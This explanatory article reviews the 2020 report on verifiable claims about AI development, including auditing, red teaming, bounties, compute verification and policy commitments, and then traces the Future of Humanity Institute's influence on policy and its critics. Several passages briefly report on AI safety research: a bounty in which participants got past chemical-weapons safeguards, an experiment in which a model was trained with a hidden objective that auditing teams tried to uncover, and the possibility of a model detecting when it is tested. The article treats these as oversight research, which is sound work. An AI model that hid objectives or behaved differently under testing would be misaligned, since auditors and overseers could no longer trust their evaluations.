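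The work began with a workshop on trust in AI, held in San Francisco in April 2019. While writing, the lead authors narrowed the subject to claims that somebody could check, partly because reviewers' comments made them wary of overreaching. The report has 59 authors and lists 30 institutions. Five authors (Jade Leung, Carina Prunkl, Brian Tse, Allan Dafoe and Markus Anderljung) gave FHI as an affiliation, and ten gave OpenAI. FHI's share was about 8%, compared with 27% for the 2018 report. None of the five lead authors was then at FHI, although Brundage had been.

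### From a promise to a verifiable claim

In the report, a verifiable claim is a statement that could turn out to be false and that people can support or undermine with evidence. It does not have to be provable with mathematical certainty.

The report gives the example of a developer promising to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". This claim is weak because people disagree about what society's interests are and a company can always point to some benefit. A stronger claim would be "we trained no model on customers' conversations between March and May", because it names an action and a period, and one training record could refute it.

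The report recommends that AI developers adopt a format engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries often use for safety cases, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. For the claim about customers' conversations, the evidence might be a log of every file that the training software opened. The argument would be that the software cannot open a file without logging it. If an auditor found a way to bypass the logging, the argument would fail even if every entry in the log were true.

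### Ten sources of evidence

Four of the mechanisms are institutional. One is third-party auditing, in which a company shows confidential information to an independent auditor, who tells others whether the company's claims are accurate. The auditor could be a private firm or a government body with the power to punish. Brundage and colleagues wanted audits to complement regulation, and recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for them.

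Red teaming provides evidence of how hard people have tried to break a system. A company's claim that its chatbot won't help anybody make nerve gas is more credible if skilled attackers have spent a month trying to get the instructions and the company publishes what they tried. Bounties extend the search to people outside the company by paying them to report flaws. Software companies already offered bounties for security flaws, and the report recommended doing the same for bias and safety problems. If a reward is large enough to attract skilled people and nobody claims it, that is some evidence that the flaw is hard to find.

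Incident sharing lets outsiders compare a company's claims with its record. But a company that admits a failure bears the bad publicity alone while its competitors learn from the mistake, so companies tend to report their successes instead. To encourage disclosure, the report suggests that a trusted third party collect confidential accounts of failures and remove the companies' names.

Two of the report's three software mechanisms are audit trails and interpretability research. An audit trail records the steps in building and running a system, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so investigators can reconstruct what happened before an accident. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. An outsider could use it to check whether a bank's model rejects applicants for the reasons the bank gives. The report warns that a clear but false explanation would create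 unjustified trust.

Privacy-preserving machine learning limits what a developer can learn about the people whose data it uses. In federated learning, the raw data stays on people's phones and only updates to the model leave them. Differential privacy adds random noise. For example, people answering an embarrassing survey question might each flip a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. If 40% of all answers are yes, about 25 percentage points came from the second flip and the other 15 from the truthful half, so the true answer is yes for about 30% of people. The researcher learns this without knowing whether any particular yes was honest. An outsider who can inspect the method can calculate how much privacy it provides instead of relying on the developer's promise.

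The last three concern hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip that protects data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the computer. In a related technique, remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software it is running, so a remote customer can check that a company is using the program it promised. In 2020 enclaves were available on ordinary processors but not on the specialized chips that developers increasingly used for AI.

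Measuring computing power more precisely would let outsiders compare how much a company says it used on a project with how much it had available. Finally, Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to pay for more computing power for academics, who have no financial interest in the result but often can't afford to test a large model or repeat an experiment.

### Checking a claim about computing power

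Suppose a company says that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The number has legal significance in Europe, because the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. Checking the claim would take several kinds of evidence:

1. **A definition.** The company and the auditor have to agree on whether to count failed runs, later fine-tuning, and the work of generating artificial training data. They also need a rule for low-precision arithmetic, which takes less hardware per operation.
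2. **The model's design.** A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. **The hardware.** Suppose the company used 5,000 chips for 35 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. This also comes to about 6 × 10²⁴.
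4. **A link to the model.** The company could show the auditor genuine records from a different, smaller model. The auditor needs evidence that the recorded training run produced the model in question.
5. **Completeness.** If the company rented 10,000 chips for those 35 days, they could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The auditor would have to find out what the other 5,000 were doing.

Calculating training compute is the easy part, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate it from either the model's design or the hardware. Showing that the figure is complete is much harder, because the company has to rule out extra training on chips in another country or under another firm's name. Cloud providers' bills, chip sales records and employees who are free to speak would help.

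Repeating the whole run would show whether the records describe the training that produced the model, but it would take 4.2 million chip-hours, or $8.4 million at $2 an hour. It would occupy Isambard-AI, a British academic supercomputer with about 5,400 chips, for roughly a month. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a cheaper method in 2023. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and inspectors would repeat only a few stretches between snapshots. Repeating 1% of the run would cost about $84,000.

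Outsiders can check some claims about AI training without an auditor. In December 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million. The next month, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because investors concluded that advanced AI might need fewer chips. DeepSeek had published the model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and said it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 2.8 million chip-hours could plausibly provide. But DeepSeek's figure excluded its earlier experiments, and outsiders could not check what those had cost.

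Even a verified figure for computing power would be weak evidence of a model's safety. For instance, a developer can train a small model on a much larger model's answers and get more dangerous abilities than the computing power used to train the small model would suggest.

### Where the mechanisms stand in late 2026

| Mechanism | Status | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Required by law in Illinois, mostly voluntary elsewhere | Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits of frontier developers |
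| Red teaming | Required by law in the EU for models with systemic risk | Developers may do the testing themselves |
| Bias and safety bounties | Voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI have paid people to find ways around their safeguards |
| Incident sharing | Required by law for serious incidents, otherwise voluntary | The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to officials |
| Audit trails | Partly covered by law | The EU AI Act includes a logging duty for high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay |
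| Interpretability | Research | Developers use it in some safety tests, but no standard method exists |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Voluntary | Common on phones, costly for large language models |
| Secure hardware | Voluntary for privacy, research for claims about training | Nvidia's main AI chips have included such protection since the H100 |
| Measurement of computing power | Estimates required by law, precise checking still research | The EU AI Act requires developers to document the computing power used in training |
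| Computing for academics | Voluntary public funding | Britain and the United States have national schemes, and SB 53 set up a group to plan one for California |

Auditing has changed most, mostly in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the new American laws. Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results. California passed one law to set standards for auditors and another to create a public register of them. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. Under California's plan, the state sets standards and private organizations do the checking. This resembles the "regulatory market" that the 2020 report discussed and that two of its authors had proposed a year earlier.

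SB 53, California's older law, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to say how far they involved outside evaluators. It does not require an audit. A false claim can lead to a fine, but only if someone discovers that it is false. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

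The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign the code. The AI Act itself also lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release. They don't depend on the companies for money, but they need the companies' agreement to get access to the models.

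The federal government has relied on companies' promises. At the White House in September 2026, six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the commitment is not legally binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered.

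In December the companies added deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. A company's claim to have hired an auditor by a given date is verifiable, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep this promise for years without completing one.

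### The Paris Call

The international version is even weaker. Nine governments and nine companies signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026, according to the copy in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is better known by the title of the Élysée's French version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments include Britain, Canada, France and Japan, but not the United States or China. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the declaration and the White House commitment.

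The signatories jointly promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers' own commitment is much more cautious. They will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no evaluators today could argue that excluding them is its existing practice. By the standard of the 2020 report, this commitment is weak because it is hard to say what would break it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

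Other parts are easier to check. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training, and an inspector could ask them to demonstrate these. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies.

### Bounties, incident reports and chips

Twitter ran the first prominent bias bounty in 2021. Researchers had complained about the software that cropped users' pictures, and the company offered a first prize of $3,500 for evidence of harm. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned.

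Safety bounties have since grown larger. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past new safeguards against questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, and the company paid out $55,000. The result let outsiders judge the safeguards without relying only on Anthropic's word. It showed that they were strong but not unbreakable, which is more useful to know than a company's own description of them as "robust".

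The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI was building when the 2020 report came out, now lists more than 1,000 cases. It relies heavily on news coverage, so it misses failures that no journalist hears about. The laws in California and the EU require developers to report some of those failures to officials, but the public may see only a summary. They also cover some cases in which a developer loses control of a model. Nothing yet resembles the neutral body the report proposed, which would collect confidential accounts of smaller failures from every company.

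The use of hardware to verify AI developers' claims has advanced most in privacy protection. Since 2024 Apple has published the software that runs on the servers behind its phones' AI features, and a phone sends data to a server only after verifying that it is running that software. Protecting the privacy of people in the training data reduces performance more. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

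Researchers are still working out how to use chips to verify how a company trained a model, but such checks could matter a great deal for agreements between countries. An appendix to the 2020 report explains that no higher authority can enforce an arms control treaty, so each country has to judge whether the others are complying, and one that suspects cheating has reason to cheat too. Code and data are too easy to copy for inspectors to track, but inspectors can count chips, and each chip can perform only so many operations a second. Researchers have since turned this suggestion into detailed designs. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification, which include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that substantial research remained before governments could rely on the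 technical layers.

### What was new in 2020

Most of the mechanisms are older than the report, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledged. Investors have relied on outside auditors since the nineteenth century. Armed forces used red teams during the Cold War, and in 1995 the software company Netscape paid people to find bugs. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots since 1976.

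Researchers had also been auditing algorithms, often without the companies' cooperation. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and concluded that it was biased against Black people. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They needed only a good set of photographs and access to the products. The systems misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

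The 2020 report's main contribution was to organize these practices around the question of what evidence would allow an outsider to believe a particular claim. This showed that the mechanisms depend on each other. For example, an auditor needs a reliable audit trail, and secure hardware could prevent the company from altering it. The report also treated computing power as a measure outsiders could use to oversee AI projects, several years before governments wrote thresholds for it into law. Officials could have chosen those thresholds without reading the report, because computing power is one of the few things a developer knows about a model before training finishes.

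The clearest successor to the 2020 report is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on the first of the ten mechanisms. Seven of its 48 authors had also worked on the 2020 report, and four were at GovAI, the organization that grew out of FHI. The paper calls for auditors to examine whole companies, including security, management decisions and models that only employees use, because a model can do harm before its release.

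They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next level involves more confidential information and is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

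### When the company picks its own auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that claims about AI safety still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have selected. Even a reputable non-profit may need a company's help. The evaluation group METR investigated what the Transparency Coalition calls "the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a site where developers share AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing the inquiry used. An investigator who needs the subject's money can't easily expand the investigation against the subject's wishes, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong.

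New York City's experience suggests that a legal duty to audit is not enough. Since 2023 the city has required employers to commission an independent bias audit, and publish the results, before using certain automated hiring tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18. The law left employers to decide whether it applied to their software, so a missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law.

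The usual reply is that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's false accounts, but fear for its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories began to pollute less.

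Far fewer people are qualified to audit AI than to measure smoke in Gujarat, so random assignment might send a hacking specialist to assess biological risks. A central fund and random rechecks would be easier to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at the companies they audit. It also recommends urgently exploring other ways to pay them. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after Enron. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same problem about the White House commitment. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in which auditors qualify.

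### Properties that nobody can measure yet

Even a completely independent auditor can only report what the available tests reveal. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A more lasting difficulty, which the 2020 report had already identified, is that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones people care about. For example, an auditor can confirm that a model refused 98% of a list of dangerous requests, but nobody can yet confirm that the model is safe, particularly if it can detect when somebody is testing it.

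This could make audits harmful as well as incomplete. A company could advertise its model as "independently audited" when the auditor had confirmed only that the company ran the tests it claimed to run. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

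One reply is that auditors can check a company's conduct without being able to measure its model's safety. They can find out whether the company delayed a release when its own rules required a delay, whether thieves could copy the model's weights, and whether managers removed bad results from a published report. Auditors in other industries routinely answer similar questions about records, computers and people.

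Deeper access may also allow better measurements. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This is a good reason to doubt an audit that relies only on customer access, though one experiment with a planted objective doesn't show that auditors could find one that arose by accident.

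Audit results also go out of date, because a company may change a model or the software around it within days of an auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

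## How the ideas reached policymakers, and objections to their influence

Officials could encounter FHI's ideas without reading its papers. Its members wrote for a government report, gave evidence to Parliament and spoke at the United Nations, and some later took jobs in AI companies and public bodies. These contacts often left public records, but the records usually show only that officials heard an idea, not that they acted on it.

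### Reports, hearings and a side event

In 2014 the British government's chief scientific adviser published a volume of evidence on innovation and risk, with a chapter by two philosophers from FHI. The chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), defined existential risk almost exactly as Bostrom had the year before. Bostrom's broad definition therefore appeared in a British government publication six years before Ord's essay for the UN. According to the volume's front matter, the contributors' views are not government policy.

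Beckstead and Ord's chapter is cautious about AI. They cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, co-written by Bostrom, in which the median estimate was an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad". Only 29 people had replied, and Beckstead and Ord advised against taking the numbers at face value. They also described a 2009 panel of leading AI researchers that had been sceptical of such fears. They concluded that the government should investigate further and include AI's long-term risks when looking for future dangers.

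Sandberg names eight FHI staff whom the UK Parliament invited to present their work. One of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt, testified to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016. He said that in surveys the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. In her next question, the chair told another witness that the chance of artificial general intelligence in the 2020s "is 10%", omitting both the "perhaps" and the attribution to experts.

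The chapter on ethics and law in the Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* quotes Cotton-Barratt on the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions and on the privacy of medical data. It also mentions a "kill switch" that Google DeepMind was developing with "academics at the University of Oxford". The Oxford researcher was Stuart Armstrong of FHI, so MPs could read about some of the institute's work on the control problem without learning that it came from FHI.

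Ord's *Three lines of defence*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning, opens with his one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe but mostly discusses "extreme" risks. That word also covers a long failure of the electricity grid, which gives more departments a reason to care. Ord borrowed his structure from industry:

1. Eight small units inside government departments would manage particular risks. The AI unit would have three officials and cost about £260,000 a year.
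2. A deputy national security adviser would hold the departments to account.
3. An independent institute outside government would audit the whole system.

He put the total cost at £8.26 million a year.

In June 2021 *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) presented a version of this plan to the public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the report, and three of Ord's FHI colleagues contributed. In this version, a chief risk officer would lead the three lines of defence. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the report also called for a national biosecurity centre, more money for technical AI safety research and a £3 million prize for technology that identifies new pathogens. Six weeks later the minister Penny Mordaunt asked for evidence to inform a national resilience strategy, in a speech that Sandberg says mentioned *Future Proof* favourably.

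In December 2021 the Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which also recommended a government chief risk officer. The similarity suggests influence, but companies had employed chief risk officers for decades, so the committee could have taken the idea from elsewhere. The government created a head of resilience instead.

The committee also had closer sources than Ord among its own members. Martin Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Des Browne was an affiliate. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), another member said that Rees's book *On the Future* had encouraged them to join the committee, in the hope of tackling existential risks from technologies such as AI. Sandberg credits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, with a large part in getting the Cambridge centre started, so the centre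 was not entirely separate from Oxford.

FHI's best-known appearance at the UN was Bostrom's talk at a side event held during the General Assembly's 70th session, described in the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). Georgia organized the event with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), and 130 people from more than 65 countries attended, according to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015). The institute's own account makes the appearance sound grander, with Sandberg writing that the UN invited Bostrom to "address the UN 70th General Assembly".

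The event was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bostrom told the audience that all the biggest existential risks came from human activity, and mostly from future technologies. His hosts were more worried that terrorists would use autonomous machines to deliver these weapons. UNICRI already had a new programme on AI and robotics, so his talk did not create its interest. But UNICRI found the contact useful enough to list a year later in a presentation about its new AI centre (UNICRI, 2016). In 2020 UNICRI co-published the Europol report on malicious uses of AI, a subject much closer to its original concern than to Bostrom's.

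### People who changed jobs

FHI's short contracts also spread its ideas. The institute hired people for two or three years so that it could take chances on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30% of them were offered a longer stay. As a side effect, FHI produced a steady supply of people who knew its vocabulary and needed jobs elsewhere.

| Person | Connection with FHI | Later posts |
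|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Early member of the AI governance team | OpenAI, then the UK AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer; the prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 |
| Markus Anderljung | AI governance researcher | GovAI, with a secondment to the UK Cabinet Office |
| Jason Matheny | Former researcher | Head of a US intelligence research agency, then the Biden White House, then head of the think tank RAND from 2022 |
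| Jan Leike | Alignment researcher | Head of alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic, where Ough found him in 2024 |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models echoes Bostrom's 2012 list of intermediate goals without citing him, and Anderljung's career may help to explain why. He knew FHI's work first-hand and was one of the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. Another was Yoshua Bengio, who had reached his own conclusions about loss of control. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners also commented on the drafts.

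The careers of former FHI researchers are good evidence that knowledge spread, but weaker evidence that it changed decisions. An AI company that hires an alignment researcher has usually already decided that alignment matters. Former FHI researchers may also change their minds and give advice that the institute would have rejected.

### The money

| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford's Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
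| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, mostly with Elon Musk's money | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After *Superintelligence* | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes money mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its two grants to FHI totaled more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave in the institute's first eleven years. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Much of the grant went unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited hiring capacity and later hiring freezes.

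In 2020 the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A donor offered to pay to expand it to worldwide forecasts, which might have warned of the second wave. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

Bostrom had published the main texts on existential risk, differential technological development, information hazards, the control problem and the unilateralist's curse before Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI. This counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money produced FHI's vocabulary. The money helped FHI hire people who could develop these ideas and take them elsewhere, which is still a form of influence and gives critics more to object to.

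### Attempts to measure influence

In a study published in *Risk Analysis* in 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library for discussions of existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they counted, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. They found little about other existential risks or about existential risks as a category, which was the idea Bostrom contributed. The UN had therefore been discussing human extinction before Ord advised it, but mostly in connection with nuclear war. António Guterres likewise began with nuclear weapons when he explained the word "existential" in 2021.

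In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold the AI safety community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argued that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations keep the community's ideas in circulation. This supports the case that careers matter, but the paper does not estimate how much the community changed any policy.

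Neither study traces a term from an FHI paper into an official text. That would require comparing successive drafts and asking the drafters why they changed the wording. Even a perfect search of official documents would miss some of the ways the ideas spread. Sandberg's report includes a 2014 photograph of Bostrom and a colleague mailing copies of *Superintelligence* to various people, any of whom might have passed on the argument without naming the book.

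### Terms that stayed among specialists

Three of the twelve concepts on Sandberg's list rarely appear in AI policy, though people do use them in debates about humanity's long-term future.

- A *singleton*, or world order with one agent at the top, could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence.
- A *crucial consideration* is one that would radically change which actions look best. Sandberg compares it to realizing that you have been holding the map upside down.
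- *Macrostrategy* is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future.

Officials can do little with any of these three terms. By contrast, a company can report a "loss of control" within 15 days, and a government can work out from "malicious use" which agencies to call. A singleton is neither good nor bad in itself, and an official who wants to discuss world government can use that term, which is plainer and more controversial. The other two terms help researchers decide what to study, whereas a department normally starts with a subject that a minister or a law has assigned to it. Macrostrategy has also had less time to spread, since FHI adopted the word only in its later years.

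A fourth idea, the windfall clause, was much more practical but still made little headway. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to share extreme profits with humanity, meaning profits equal to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. If the threshold were 1% and world output were $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit reached $1.2 trillion, several times the largest any company has reported.

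No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, although signing would cost nothing today. The clause had a clear definition and a legal design, but no one with the power to adopt it had a pressing reason to do so. A company that expects windfall profits has a reason to refuse, and other companies would gain little beyond publicity. Governments can tax large profits without asking for a pledge. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company might also abandon such a commitment. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, with the excess to go to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

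Four examples are too few to establish a rule, and officials rarely use the term "unilateralist's curse" either, even though it describes a practical problem in releasing AI models. But the comparison suggests that FHI's backing was not enough to get a term into policy.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* argued in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" that fear of extinction distracts people from biased software, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes, and flatters companies by making their products seem immensely powerful. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, more than 100 organizations, including trade unions and human rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI.

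Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. Raising public concern about one risk therefore does not seem to reduce concern about another.

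Official attention is harder to expand, because an institute has a limited number of staff. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. One set of risks did displace another in this case. But the government cited national security and crime as its reasons, and the change came soon after a new American administration had turned against the language of AI safety. Long-term risk to humanity was at most a small part of the reason. A legislature can deal with both kinds of risk, as the EU's AI Act does by regulating AI used in hiring, policing and credit scoring as well as the most capable models.

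### One network of donors and experts

The sharpest criticism of FHI's influence came partly from inside the institute. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of existential risk. They called these values the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up welfare across all future people. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.)

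Cremer and Kemp did not deny that humanity could go extinct, but they wanted researchers to study that possibility separately from the question of which futures would be worth having, and to give many more people a say in that question. They worried that people who accept enormous estimates of what is at stake might use them to justify dangerous measures, such as the surveillance discussed in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. They also wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop their paper, largely for fear of offending funders.

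Ord's evidence to the Lords shows how money, expertise and advice could come from the same source. He told the committee that he and his colleagues had identified three possible philanthropic sources for the bodies he proposed, and his summary put the potential funding at around £5 million. About 20 experts had also expressed interest in leading or working in them. The offer was public, and a government short of money and specialists might reasonably welcome it. But the people who warned of the danger would also have helped to staff and fund the institute that audited the government's response.

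Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Earlier that year RAND, which Matheny then led, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. The report established access and a shared outlook, but not which parts of the order would have been different without the money.

A small network became influential because governments routinely take advice from people with a stake in the outcome, and few others were studying these risks when FHI began. This doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint, since studying the risks early does not entitle a group to choose everyone else's values. Congress partly solved the problem by accident when it defined existential risk as human extinction alone. That definition left out Bostrom's views about a good future, which was close to the separation Cremer and Kemp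 wanted.

### The transhumanist inheritance

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued that transhumanism and six related movements share roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human life and improve human abilities far beyond their present limits. The other movements in the acronym are Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres claimed that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence while presenting their own members as the safest people to oversee it. They wanted developers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

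Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to win public support by emphasizing safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that warnings about existential risk then served as an inoculation, in which supporters admit a technology's dangers early so that later criticism does less damage. In her account, the movement warns about superintelligence while continuing to promote it.

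FHI's historical connection to transhumanism is not in doubt. Ough reports that Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and FHI's first large project was on human enhancement. In his final report, Sandberg says that the institute did not regard the present human condition as the best one. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes the permanent failure to develop advanced technology, which many people would not call a catastrophe.

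Bostrom's 1996 email strengthened the critics' suspicions. In it, he told the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres found the email, and in January 2023 Bostrom published it himself with an apology, saying he "completely" repudiated it. Critics also objected to his statement that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. After investigating, Oxford told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

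Gleiberman's theory does not easily explain people who took the warnings seriously enough to oppose the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky began as a transhumanist who wanted to create superintelligence, and he now campaigns to stop anyone from building it. If the talk of danger were only a way to protect the technology, he would be unlikely to lead the opposition. Her theory fits Bostrom better, since he still wants superintelligence to arrive, but he has said so openly for more than twenty years.

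### How much an idea's origin matters

An argument does not become false because its author held other objectionable views, and the calculation behind the unilateralist's curse is the same whoever does it. Later adopters also had their own reasons and did not need to share Bostrom's hopes for a future in space. Guterres was worried about nuclear weapons, and Johnson quoted Ord because he wanted countries to cut their carbon emissions. Britain's cybersecurity agency warns about malicious use of AI because it has to deal with the attacks.

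The origins of a claim matter more when readers cannot check it. They can test whether a rule about reporting incidents produces useful reports, but not whether the chance of existential catastrophe is one in six. That estimate depends on the judgement of the person who made it and on what that person counts as a catastrophe. Ord labelled the figures in his evidence "rough personal estimates" and told the Lords that other experts would differ. An official who repeats the number without that label is relying on Ord's authority, so it is fair to ask who Ord is, who paid for his work and what kind of future he wants.
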